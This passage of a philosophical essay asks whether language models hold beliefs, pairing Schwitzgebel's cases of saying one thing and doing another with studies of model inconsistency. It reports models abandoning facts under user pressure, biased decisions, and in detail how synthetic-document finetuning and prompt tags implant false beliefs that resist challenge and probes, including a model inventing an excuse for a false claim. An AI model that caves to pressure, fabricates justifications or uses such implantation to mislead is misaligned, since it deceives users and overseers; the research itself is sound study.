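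By the standard of perfect consistency, this is a clear failure, because nobody offered the models any evidence against the facts. Judging the models by the other standards would take more data than the paper reports. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving in at a turn if it did so in any of the five runs. With 20 turns, a model had up to 100 chances to fail on each fact, and the paper doesn't report how often it failed. A model that gave in once in 100 turns would be steady enough for most purposes. The study also had no human group, so the results can't show whether models do worse than people would after the same 20 challenges.

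Sokol and colleagues observe that, at the point of giving in, no model kept asserting the fact while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument. But a model that did this would not have counted as giving in, so the observation adds little. It would be more informative to know how many models did this at earlier turns, and whether the models that gave in returned to the truth later.

Some models elaborated on the claims they agreed to. After GPT-4o agreed that the earth is flat, it explained that ships recede into the distance instead of dipping below the horizon and that the sun circles overhead like a lamp. This looks like drawing conclusions from a new belief, and also like telling a story the user asked for. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that a model openly framed as hypothetical, but they accept that they can't rule out pretence, because a model can play along without saying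 so.

### Uneven patterns and single verdicts

Someone could object that we shouldn't ask whether a model is coherent enough to have beliefs, because any single verdict, even a qualified one such as "quasi-belief", suggests a slightly unreliable human believer. When we hear that a friend half believes a bridge is safe, we can guess that she will cross it nervously and avoid driving a lorry over it. A model's weaknesses may not follow a familiar pattern. It may defend the claim that the earth is round against every scientific objection, then give it up when a user appeals to friendship. On this view, a model's resemblance to a believer may be as misleading as the resemblance of a rationalisation to good reasoning, of which it isn't a weak form. It would be safer to describe what the model does in each context and make no general claim.

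Chalmers considers a version of this objection, that models are too unstable or too unlike humans for us to interpret them as having beliefs. He replies that a core of consistency is enough for an observer to ascribe many quasi-beliefs, even if models are too inconsistent in some domains to have any there. He thinks current models have a reasonably large core. On this view, GPT-4's inconsistency about manganese would not count against its quasi-belief about Paris.

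This answers the objection when a model is uneven between subjects. It is less convincing when the model is uneven about a single proposition. The pliable model's neutral answers about cobalt are perfectly consistent, but whether they are enough for belief depends on what else people expect when they hear that the model believes something. If they expect it to stand by its answer, the ascription will mislead them, even though it summarises the neutral answers correctly.

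The critic's proposal also has a drawback, because nobody can test every context in advance, and a description that covers only the contexts already tested doesn't help predict behavior in new ones. People ascribe beliefs because a few observations then let them predict many others, so the useful question is which of those predictions hold for models. For the strongest models, Smolin and Wilder's results support predicting bets and decisions from stated probabilities, at least in the kinds of problem they tested. Their results don't support predicting that a model will keep to those probabilities when a user argues with it, so that has to be tested directly.

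## Saying one thing and doing another, in people and in models

A model may state one probability and then act in a way that fits a different one. Similarly, people sometimes sincerely assert a claim but behave as though it were false, and philosophers disagree about what such people believe.

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and concluded that all races are equally intelligent. She defends this view sincerely and well, but when she looks at a new class, the Black students never seem bright to her. A good comment from one of them surprises her more than it would from a white or Asian student, although her Black students do just as well as the others. This affects her marking, and on a hiring committee she needs more evidence to be convinced that a Black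 applicant is capable. Juliet may know all this and want to change. She sometimes makes a point of interpreting Black students' comments generously, but she can't always be vigilant, and her efforts can turn into condescension.

Another of his characters, Ben, reads an email saying that the bridge he takes to work will close for a month. He realises straight away that he needs a different route, but he still drives towards the bridge the next two mornings. He also forgets to leave early, and persuades his wife to collect the dry cleaning without noticing that his new route goes past the shop.

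In an example from the philosopher Tamar Gendler, a man stands on a glass skywalk high above the ground. He is sure the glass will hold him, but he trembles. In 2008 Gendler introduced the word *alief* for an automatic, habitual response pattern like this, which can conflict with a person's beliefs. The man alieves that he is in danger even though he believes he is safe.

### What Juliet believes

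Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman hold that people like Juliet believe what they say. They think belief belongs to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument, and that something else governs habits. Zimmerman supports this by considering how we criticise people. If a man absent-mindedly takes rubbish to where the bin used to be, it would be inappropriate to call him ignorant or argue with him, as we might if he believed the bin was still there. Schwitzgebel replies that our reactions to these cases are mixed. Ben can call himself stupid for thinking the bridge was open, and a friend can remind him of the email. We can praise Juliet for how well she assesses the research, but not for having deep egalitarian convictions.

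David Hunter thinks that in at least some such cases people believe what their behaviour suggests. On his account, believing something means being disposed to act and react in ways that would achieve your goals if it were true. On this account, Juliet believes that Black people are less intelligent but is *alienated* from that belief, much as a smoker can want a cigarette and disown the desire. Schwitzgebel sees the appeal of this, since Juliet's students and colleagues have to deal with her daily behaviour, and if he had to choose, he would ascribe the racist belief to her. But nobody says, "I believe that Black people are less intelligent, and that belief is false." Because Juliet rejects the claim, she lacks some of the dispositions of a person who believes it, such as the disposition to defend it in an argument.

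Brie Gertler seems to hold that people in this position believe both things. Schwitzgebel objects, as he does about Antonio, that this adds nothing once we have described the person's mixed dispositions. Fred Sommers distinguishes two ways of believing, which are taking the world to be a certain way, as an animal without language might, and taking a sentence to be true. On his view, Juliet could hold racist beliefs in the first way and egalitarian beliefs in the second. But blatant racism shocks Juliet, so she does more than agree with an egalitarian sentence.

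Rowbottom's proposal that degrees of belief can vary with context implies that Juliet is egalitarian in a debate and much less so in front of a class. The proposal fits Ben fairly well, because Schwitzgebel allows that all of Ben's dispositions may agree while he reads the email and conflict again later. It fits Juliet less well, because both her tendencies can operate at once. For example, she could accept the conclusion of a Black student's essay on racial equality and still give the essay too low a grade.

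Schwitzgebel holds that Juliet and Ben are in between believing and not believing. As with the child who learned about the Pilgrims, a simple yes or no may still be enough for a limited purpose. Someone predicting what Juliet will argue in a debate can say that she believes in racial equality, and a Black student warning another about Juliet's class can say that she doesn't.

One difficulty with this answer is that Ben seems to know that the bridge is closed, and most philosophers think that knowing something entails believing it. Schwitzgebel denies this entailment. He suggests that knowledge involves a capacity, while belief involves a tendency. Ben can recall that the bridge is closed, but he doesn't reliably use that information.

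Schwitzgebel also has a practical reason for rejecting Zimmerman's and Gendler's view. If sincere agreement were enough for belief, people could regard themselves as free of racist attitudes as soon as they held the right opinions. This is a good reason to pay attention to Juliet's behaviour, but it doesn't show that her behaviour is part of what she believes. Gendler can agree that the behaviour matters morally and call it a racist alief, so long as aliefs are a different kind of state from beliefs.

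### The objection to alief as a separate kind of state

Gendler argues that beliefs differ from aliefs because beliefs, by their nature, change in response to evidence, while aliefs change only as habits do. Juliet presumably formed her opinion by reading studies and would revise it if better studies contradicted it, but the evidence doesn't affect her first impressions of students.

The strongest objection is that responding to evidence doesn't separate the two groups of states. Many habits respond to evidence quickly. When Schwitzgebel starts parking in a new place, he may immediately set off in the right direction from his office, without thinking. Ashby Plant and colleagues claimed in 2009 that implicit prejudice against Black people had fallen dramatically among people with a lot of exposure to Barack Obama's presidential campaign. But considered opinions can be stubborn. Juliet's egalitarianism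 is connected to her politics, and Schwitzgebel suspects that many liberals would be very slow to change their minds if good evidence against racial equality appeared.

The automatic responses also include judgements, as when Juliet judges that a particular applicant is weak or Ben plans his errands as if the bridge were open. Conversely, a logic teacher probably spots a fallacy in a student's homework by quick pattern recognition. If so, reasoning and habit are not clearly separate, and limiting belief to either one would be arbitrary.

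Gendler could give up the sharp boundary and still use "alief" for the clearest cases, such as the man on the skywalk. Schwitzgebel agrees that the man believes the floor is solid. The man's trembling departs from the pattern for that belief in a narrow and arguably excusable way, and he draws few conclusions from it. He presumably wouldn't warn other visitors or ask the owners to close the skywalk. Juliet's reactions have much wider effects, influencing her conclusions about who deserves a job or a good mark. When a language model's words and behaviour conflict, we can similarly ask how much the conflict affects its inferences and decisions.

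### Bias that appears only in some tests

Schwitzgebel presumes that Juliet would do badly on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories by pressing one of two keys. Even people with egalitarian values tend to respond faster when a marginalised group shares a key with negative words than when it shares one with positive words. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted the test to language models by replacing reaction times with written choices.

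The researchers first gave GPT-4 existing tests for bias, which it passed. When a question about people from different groups didn't contain enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98 per cent of the time. Earlier work had found that it largely refused to agree with stereotypical statements. The researchers then gave it lists of words and told it to write one of two labels after each word. With the labels "black" and "white", it put "white" after all eight pleasant words in one list and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

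Bai and colleagues ran tests like this on eight models and 21 stereotypes. They scored each answer from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. If the labels are Julia and Ben, a model scores 1 by giving Julia all the words about weddings and Ben all the words about offices. The average score showed bias in the expected direction for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

Because this task forces a choice for every word, a model could produce stereotyped pairs by recognising the stereotype and treating the task as one about associations. A person who rejected the stereotype could do the same. Bai and colleagues accept something close to this. They don't necessarily want a model with no such associations, because it might be unable to detect stereotypes.

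Their decision tasks are better evidence because they don't ask for associations. In one, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It was more likely to give Ben the management workshop. Given a Black and a white candidate, it was more likely to recommend the white one for an executive job and the Black one for a secretarial job. Across the eight models, decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than the word choices.

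The bias therefore affects GPT-4's decisions, as Juliet's affects hers, but it depends on comparing two people. When the researchers described one person at a time and asked for a yes or no, GPT-4 was less biased. It agreed that female students should study science 91 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the humanities. Juliet's bias affects how she marks a single essay, so GPT-4 seems to depart from egalitarian behaviour less widely than she does, but more widely than the trembling man departs from his belief that the glass is safe.

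The researchers also had GPT-4 do the word task and the decision task in one prompt. When its bias score on the words was one point higher, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high. This looks like a single tendency affecting both tasks, but GPT-4's word pairs were already in the context when it made the decision, so they may have influenced it.

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) measured a model's implicit bias, then measured its explicit bias by asking it to reflect on the same answers, so both measurements concerned the same groups. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this study found that the two kinds of bias often diverge and that methods for reducing explicit bias may leave implicit associations unchanged.

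### Stated values and advice

Psychologists often measure people's traits by asking whether they agree with statements such as "I am quick to express an opinion". Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues tested whether a model's answers to such questions predict the advice it gives (*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, 2026). They reworded 155 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as claims about what the model would recommend, then turned these into 2,262 realistic dilemmas, each with one option that fitted the statement and one that conflicted with it. Twenty-five models gave advice in their own words, and another model matched each reply to one of the two options.

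The models' answers about their values did not predict their advice well. For example, models often agreed that people should think before acting but recommended impulsive actions in the dilemmas.

Random variation in the advice is unlikely to explain this. The researchers sampled 20 replies to each dilemma, and on average more than 91 per cent of a model's replies favoured the same option, even where the people they asked were evenly divided. The advice therefore seems to reflect steady dispositions that differ from the ones the models claim. However, the researchers told the models to commit to one option, so a model that would normally advise a user to wait and think may have had to choose. A person who values caution can also think boldness is right in a particular case, so single mismatches prove little.

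*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* describes a similar test that pairs questions about opinions, values or theories with questions about what to do. One pair asks whether all children should finish their education before they start work, then casts the model as a careers counsellor whose student is struggling at school. A model that says yes to the first question and then steers the student towards an early job counts as inconsistent. The same objection applies here, because a counsellor might believe the general rule but make an exception for this student.

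### Stated confidence, bets and diagnoses

A bet leaves less room for exceptions, because a probability and a price together determine which side is worth taking. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models how likely various future events were, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They showed the models the market's probabilities and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. If a model gives an event a 60 per cent chance and the market implies 40 per cent, it should bet that the event will happen. If the market implies 75 per cent, it should bet against the event, even though it rates it as more likely than not.

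At most 79 per cent of any model's bets were on the side its stated probability favoured. For the GPT models the share was often below half, which is worse than tossing a coin. Most of the models had bet correctly in simple cases such as a fair coin toss, so they could work out a good bet when the probabilities were clear.

The models may have changed their beliefs after seeing the market's probabilities, but this doesn't easily explain bets on the wrong side. A model that starts at 60 per cent and moves part of the way towards a market at 40 per cent should still bet on the event, only with less money. The directions of the models' bets also remained about 85 to 90 per cent correlated when the researchers changed the goal the models were supposed to maximise. This suggests that a model's bets followed some rule unrelated to its stated probability, such as betting on whichever outcome seemed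 more likely, regardless of the price.

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a small pilot study, suggests that bets can contain information about a model's confidence. Models staked fictional coins on their answers. Answers backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99 per cent of the time, and answers with tiny stakes were much less reliable. The pilot compared bets with whether the answers were right, whereas Pal and colleagues compared them with what the models had said. A model's bets can therefore be a good guide to when it is right and still conflict with its stated probabilities.

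Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models changed them. A consistent model should stand by its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that greater confidence always went with standing firm more often, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions when the researchers measured its confidence by its token probabilities, so greater confidence almost always went with giving up answers more often.

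Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed a test that doesn't require any assumption about what a model wants. If a model's stated probability were its real degree of belief, and its choices depended on that belief, its decisions should give no further information about the outcome. Suppose a model gives each of two patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease but diagnoses it only in the one who has it. Its decision then contains information that the stated probability left out.

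The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in young children. For each of 200 cases per task, they asked for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities lacked. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting patients' true conditions by an average of 16 per cent for heart disease but only 2 per cent for fever.

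Their other test was whether a model's choices moved towards the actions better suited to a sick patient as its stated probability rose. The choices clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations. In six the evidence didn't show a definite shift, and in one, Llama on fever, the choices sometimes moved the wrong way.

Juliet's considered opinion rests on better evidence than her reactions do, whereas these models' decisions drew on information missing from their statements. This may be partly because models report round numbers. If a model reports "30 per cent" for everyone whose chance it estimates at between 25 and 35 per cent, its decisions can still reflect differences within that range. Yamin and colleagues also point out that passing both tests wouldn't prove that the stated probability is the model's real belief, since a sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and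 still pass.

### Knowing that a move is blocked and making it

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* provides the closest parallel to Ben. The researchers placed gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a nine-by-nine grid described in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. It saw the whole grid before every move. In three cases the paper gives as illustrations, the model ran into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. It could state the fact but didn't use it when it moved, much as Ben can say that the bridge is closed and still drive towards it.

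Three selected cases don't show how common this is, so the researchers also estimated the gap over 3,194 moves from 200 attempts. They used probes to estimate where the model thought it was and whether it had the key, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The gap is how much less valuable the model's actual move was than the best move, given those estimates. It was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

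Reasoning did not make the model's estimated position more precise. A probe identified the exact square 34.8 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 13.1 per cent after it. So the moves seem to have become more consistent with the model's information without that information becoming clearer.

But the size of the gap is uncertain, because the estimated values didn't predict the model's choices well. They predicted 29.2 per cent of its moves before it reasoned and 45.2 per cent afterwards, where random guessing among four directions would get 25 per cent. So some apparent failures to act on a belief may be errors in estimating what the model was trying to do.

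### What could play the parts of habit and reflection

Psychologists often explain the gap between what people say and do by distinguishing fast, automatic processes from slow, deliberate ones. On this view, Juliet's first impression of a student is automatic, and she has to make an effort to correct it. A language model has no obvious equivalent of these two processes. GPT-4 rejects a stereotype in response to one prompt and pairs "painful" with "black" in response to another, but the same network chooses the tokens in the same way both times. The word test doesn't rule out deliberation either. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with the human test, which relies on reaction times rather than written choices.

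The best candidate for the automatic part is what a model learns from ordinary text. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory that implicit bias in people comes from absorbing patterns in their surroundings rather than from deep-seated prejudice. Researchers have supported this theory with simple programs that represent a word by the words it tends to occur with. Trained on ordinary text, these programs reproduce associations like those people show in the Implicit Association Test. A chatbot gets similar associations from its original training, and its developers later train it to reject stereotypes. Bai and colleagues suggest that this later training may work like the social norms that teach people to express prejudice less openly. If so, the conflict comes from two stages of training that affect the same weights.

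Written reasoning is the best candidate for reflection in models. It reduced the gap in the grid, and *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports that it reduces some implicit biases but not others. Prompts can also make a model check itself. When Pal and colleagues told models to keep to beliefs they were confident in and be flexible about the rest, Llama's consistency when challenged rose from 0.585 to 0.75 on one measure. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word associations when asked whether it could be wrong. However, that question implies that there may be a mistake, and GPT-4 largely failed to notice the bias when Bai and colleagues asked it to moderate its own answers.

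The grid experiments also give reason to doubt that written reasoning always works like reflection. The model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning, well before it stated a decision, so much of the text after that point may not have affected the choice. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, it switched to that move in every case where its preference for its first choice was below 70 per cent, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where that preference was at least 95 per cent. People can also be talked out of a decision, but Juliet can usually tell her own second thoughts from a stranger's remark. The model often seems to have followed the text even when it hadn't written it.

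People and models also differ in how long self-correction lasts. Juliet can't stay vigilant all day, but over several years she may change her first impressions. A model doesn't get tired, and a developer can make it reason before every answer. But a correction in one conversation doesn't carry over to the next unless someone includes it in the context or retrains the model.

Saying one thing and doing another requires the same subject to do both. Juliet both holds the opinion and marks the essays. Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, because stating a belief can change what a person does next. Their results therefore count as saying one thing and doing another only if the beliefs belong to the trained model and not to a single conversation.

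### Whether the gaps shrink with capability

| Study | Most capable models tested | Gap | In more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | Stereotyped word choices, despite passing explicit tests | Larger |
| Pal and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Bets against stated probabilities | No reliable improvement |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5 with high reasoning | Decisions contain information that stated probabilities lack | Smaller |
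| *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* | GPT-5.6 Terra | Different responses to equivalent questions | Much smaller |

The gap between stated probabilities and decisions seems to shrink. In Yamin and colleagues' study, adding the model's decision reduced the prediction error by about 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and by 5 or 6 per cent for the other models. Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities predict the decisions of the most capable models well. These two results aren't fully independent, because Wilder is an author of both papers.

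Pal and colleagues' results were less hopeful. A model's accuracy didn't reliably predict how well its bets matched its beliefs, and in some cases better-calibrated models did worse. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the events it calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Their models were older than the best ones in Smolin and Wilder's study, and their task was harder, because a model had to compare its own probability with a market's. Either difference might explain the disagreement, and testing the newer models on the same market questions would help show which.

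On the word test, the larger models Bai and colleagues examined generally showed stronger biases than the two smallest. This may be because larger models have learned the stereotypes better and are better at a task that seems to call for them, rather than because they are more prejudiced. Bias in the decision tasks, which don't call for associations, showed no clear relationship to size.

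## Fine-tuned models that assert a claim but may not reason from it

GPT-4's tendency to reject stereotypes in one task and apply them in the next was an unintended by-product of its training, but a similar gap can open when a developer deliberately teaches a model a claim. Suppose she trains a model to repeat the sentence "Cobalt has atomic number 28" every time. If the model still gives 30 as the number of neutrons in an atom of cobalt-57, it is calculating with 27, the correct atomic number, and the training has changed what it asserts without changing what it infers.

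### Why training can separate the two

Training a model on the sentence "The atomic number of cobalt is 28" only makes those words more likely to follow one another. It doesn't check what the model will write about cobalt's neutrons, and that answer changes only if it depends, in the right way, on some of the weights that training changed. Reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores a model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely, has the same limitation. A model can get the reward by using 28 for cobalt in everything it does, or by learning a narrow habit of writing "28" after the words "atomic number of cobalt". Schwitzgebel's schoolchild, who can give the date when the Pilgrims landed but isn't sure who they were, has learned something like this habit.

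Early attempts to change single facts in a model often had narrow effects of this kind. Some well-known editing methods treat one part of the network as a lookup table. To make a model say that the capital of France is Rome, an editor finds the layer that seems to hold the fact, takes the internal activity that represents France as the key, and changes the weights so that this key retrieves Rome instead of Paris. At first, researchers mostly checked whether the model would repeat the new fact, but in 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether it would also update facts that follow from the new one. One of their edits changes the birthplace of Harriet Tubman, the American abolitionist, to Barnstable. The model should then also say that she was born in Massachusetts instead of Maryland, but edited models often failed to make such changes.

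In the same year Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse". They fine-tuned models on sentences that named an invented person and then described them, for example as the composer of a certain piece of music. The models could say what the person had composed, but when asked who had composed the piece, they almost never gave the name. They could reverse the sentence when it was in the prompt, so they were able to infer "B is A" from "A is B", but training had taught them to continue the sentence in only one direction.

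### Three ways to implant a false claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared a newer editing method with two others. They went beyond testing whether a model repeats a new claim and measured what they call *belief depth*, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. This covers whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether the claim survives scrutiny and challenge, and whether the model represents the claim internally as it does truths.

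They wrote 24 claims and grouped them into four classes by how plausible each would seem to the model. Two of the classes depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | In 2022 Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution |
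| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The United States dropped its April 2025 tariffs within days and never imposed them |

The last class hardly tests whether a model can give up a belief, because the model had no information about these events. One of them, the attacks on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, really happened.

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including background and consequences. They needed this detail because a false claim raises questions about everything connected with it. If gravity follows an inverse-cube law, for example, someone has to decide whether the Earth's year has a different length. They then tried three ways of implanting each claim separately in Llama 3.3 70B.

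- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to make the claim convincing, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **Editing.** They broke the description into single-sentence facts and applied AlphaEdit, a 2025 method of the lookup-table kind that tries to leave the rest of the model's knowledge alone.
- **Synthetic document finetuning.** A language model listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, thought of specific documents of each kind, wrote them and revised them. The researchers then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens in all, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

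The training data included web pages because a model trained only on the synthetic documents brings up the claim too often. For example, a model trained only on documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug to a user who asked about careers in health policy. Slocum and colleagues also began each synthetic document with a fixed tag that the model wasn't trained to predict. The model still learned the content but volunteered the claim mainly when the tag was present.

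### Using the claim

A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F) should do more than give that number when asked. Slocum and colleagues tested this by giving the models practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked about consequences without mentioning the claim, for example with questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries. Other questions asked for rough estimates of quantities the claim would affect, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens may wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each answer better fit the false claim or the truth.

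Prompted models and models trained on synthetic documents mostly used the claims, though much less reliably in practical tasks when the claim was egregious. Edited models mostly did not use them. One subtle claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, a discovery attributed to an invented Dr Elena Marconi. When a user asked whether a finance degree should require psychology courses, the prompted and document-trained models recommended the courses and cited Marconi's research. The edited model listed arguments for each side and did not mention her.

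AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage here because it replaces one short item with another, and these claims were stories. Shortening the Kansas claim to "the amendment passed" leaves the model unable to connect it with the other facts in the story. Including the context attaches the new information partly to the surrounding words. Adding more rewordings of each fact didn't reliably help. The result shows that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a complicated claim, but it is weaker evidence about edits to a single association, such as France and Paris.

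Another experiment in the paper separates assertion from inference more cleanly because it keeps the amount of training the same. Slocum and colleagues always used 40,000 documents but varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents paraphrased the same few paragraphs. More varied documents, which showed the claim applied in different settings, made little difference to how the models answered direct questions but greatly improved how they used the claim in tasks and reasoning. A developer who tested only direct questions would have thought the paraphrases worked just as well.

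Models trained on varied documents could also use the claim in new settings. Although all the documents were in English, the models gave matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

### Defending the claim

Prompting did about as well as document training on the tests of use, but much worse when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, a system prompt told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. Asked about the Kansas vote, the prompted and edited models correctly said that voters had rejected the amendment, while the document-trained model repeated that it had passed by 52 to 48 per cent. In this case, the edit seems not to have changed even what the model asserted.

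In another test, the researchers told the model that a different model with some false beliefs had written the text, and asked what was false in it. The document-trained model objected to a minor detail of the abortion ban that followed the vote but did not dispute the result. Claude also debated the models over four turns, arguing that the claim led to contradictions. Document-trained models usually kept the claim, except for some egregious claims, while prompted models often abandoned it. Some of Claude's arguments were weak. In the published Kansas debate, it mostly objected that a 52 to 48 vote was too narrow to have such immediate effects, which is a poor reason to doubt the result.

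Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, then had it reason critically for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. None of their methods of lengthening the reasoning consistently weakened the claims, and the model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one example, it noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

A model told to *pretend* a claim is true also scores high on direct questions, so the researchers tested for pretence by putting models in situations where acting on the claim would cause real harm. For the subtle claims and the events before the cutoff, the model told to pretend used the claim much less in these situations than the document-trained model did. Someone who is pretending can see the danger and has a reason to stop, unlike someone who believes the claim.

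Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on chats in which a system prompt said that the facts were false and told the model to pretend otherwise. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer treated the claims as true. In contrast, when every synthetic document began with a notice saying that it was written to make models believe something false, the notice weakened the training's effect only for egregious claims. So a model can be trained to assert a claim thousands of times within a role without becoming disposed to assert it outside the role. They suspect that the role absorbs the effect of the training.

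Document-trained models did often give up the claim when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. This is only weak evidence against belief, because a believer should respond to good evidence. But a search that returned the *false* account moved the original model about as far toward the claim, even though it had plenty of reason to reject that account. These models seem to defer to any authoritative text, whichever side it supports.

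### The model that uses the inverse cube and rejects it

Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents in which Newton had discovered an inverse-cube law of gravity, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*³. Under this law, doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the force between them to an eighth, whereas under the real law it falls to a quarter. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false.

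This model reasons from the inverse-cube law until someone asks it to check the law, and then rejects it. That is almost the opposite of asserting a claim without reasoning from it. Schwitzgebel's Ben similarly drives towards a bridge that he can tell you is closed.

The request to find a mistake may have prompted the denial. Anyone told that a text contains a falsehood will look for the most likely error, and might pick out something she had believed until then. But the Kansas model received the same kind of request and criticised a different detail, so the request doesn't force a model to reject the implanted claim. The gravity model could still draw on the true law, and the request was enough to make it do so.

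Alternatively, the model may have believed the true law all along and treated the physics problems as exercises about an imaginary universe. A student can do that, but normally because a teacher has described the exercise that way, and an ordinary physics question doesn't. The training would have had to give the model a standing habit of pretending about gravity, with no sign of the pretence until somebody asked for a critique. A dispositionalist doesn't need to decide whether the model was pretending or weakly believed the false law. Either way, it uses the inverse-cube law in calculations and rejects it on review, so I think it is in between believing* and not believing* that law.

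Her theory also suggests why belief in egregious claims stays patchy. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as an apple on a tree. Under the inverse-square law, its acceleration towards the Earth is 1/3,600 of the apple's, which agrees with observation. An inverse-cube law would make it 1/216,000. Someone who believed the inverse-cube law would need a different account of the Moon, the tides, satellites and the length of the year. Forty thousand documents can't revise everything a model has learned about these subjects, so many of its old dispositions remain. By contrast, believing that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer in 2022, one of the claims about events before the cutoff, requires almost no other changes. Document training may succeed so well with plausible claims partly because believing them involves changing fewer dispositions.

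### What the probes found

To study representations, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false statements about general knowledge, then applied it to pairs of statements, one agreeing with the implanted claim and one with the truth. They counted an implant as successful if the probe labelled the false statement true and the true statement false. Both prompting and document training usually succeeded by this test, except with egregious claims.

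The prompted models often dropped the same claims as soon as the researchers challenged them, so this probe can read "true" for a belief that a model would abandon under mild pressure. The context also mattered. When the system prompt told the models to scrutinise what they had learned, the probe's readings fell more for prompted claims than for document-trained ones.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test of whether any probe of this kind could tell implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and left 20 other topics untouched. For each topic, they trained a probe on all the others and tested it on that one. These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

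The probes could detect the subtle claims, among others, although the larger Llama model had usually defended them. Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference need not be a sign of disbelief. When they broke one probe down into simpler features, some features responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal or surprising something was. The synthetic documents contained far more words like "surprising" than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have partly detected how the documents were written.

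### One model that adopts any claim in its prompt

Document training requires a new training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would adopt any claim a developer placed in a special tag in its system prompt. They generated about 10,000 false claims in 31 subjects, from astronomy to video games, and up to 500 documents for each claim. They placed each document after a system prompt with its claim in the tag, and trained the model to predict only the document. They then tested the model on claims it had never seen.

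They explicitly use "believes" to mean that a model behaves as if it believes, which is close to Schwitzgebel's belief*. Their *belief rate* is the share of answers in which the model acts on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B had a rate of 0.09. Training on 100 claims raised it to 0.65, and training on 10,000 to 0.86. An appendix gives lower rates for answers that don't mention the prompt, about 0.54 after 100 claims and 0.76 after 4,000, so the upward trend is more certain than the exact numbers.

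Some of the replies closely resemble a believer's. One claim was that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked how old the company was, a model trained this way wrote in its reasoning that it remembered the founding, subtracted 1995 from 2023, and answered 28. Another model was told that Apple's own history page says the company began in Cupertino in 1976. It replied that a change of branding in 2006 had confused people. It had invented this explanation, as a person might to defend a belief she was sure of.

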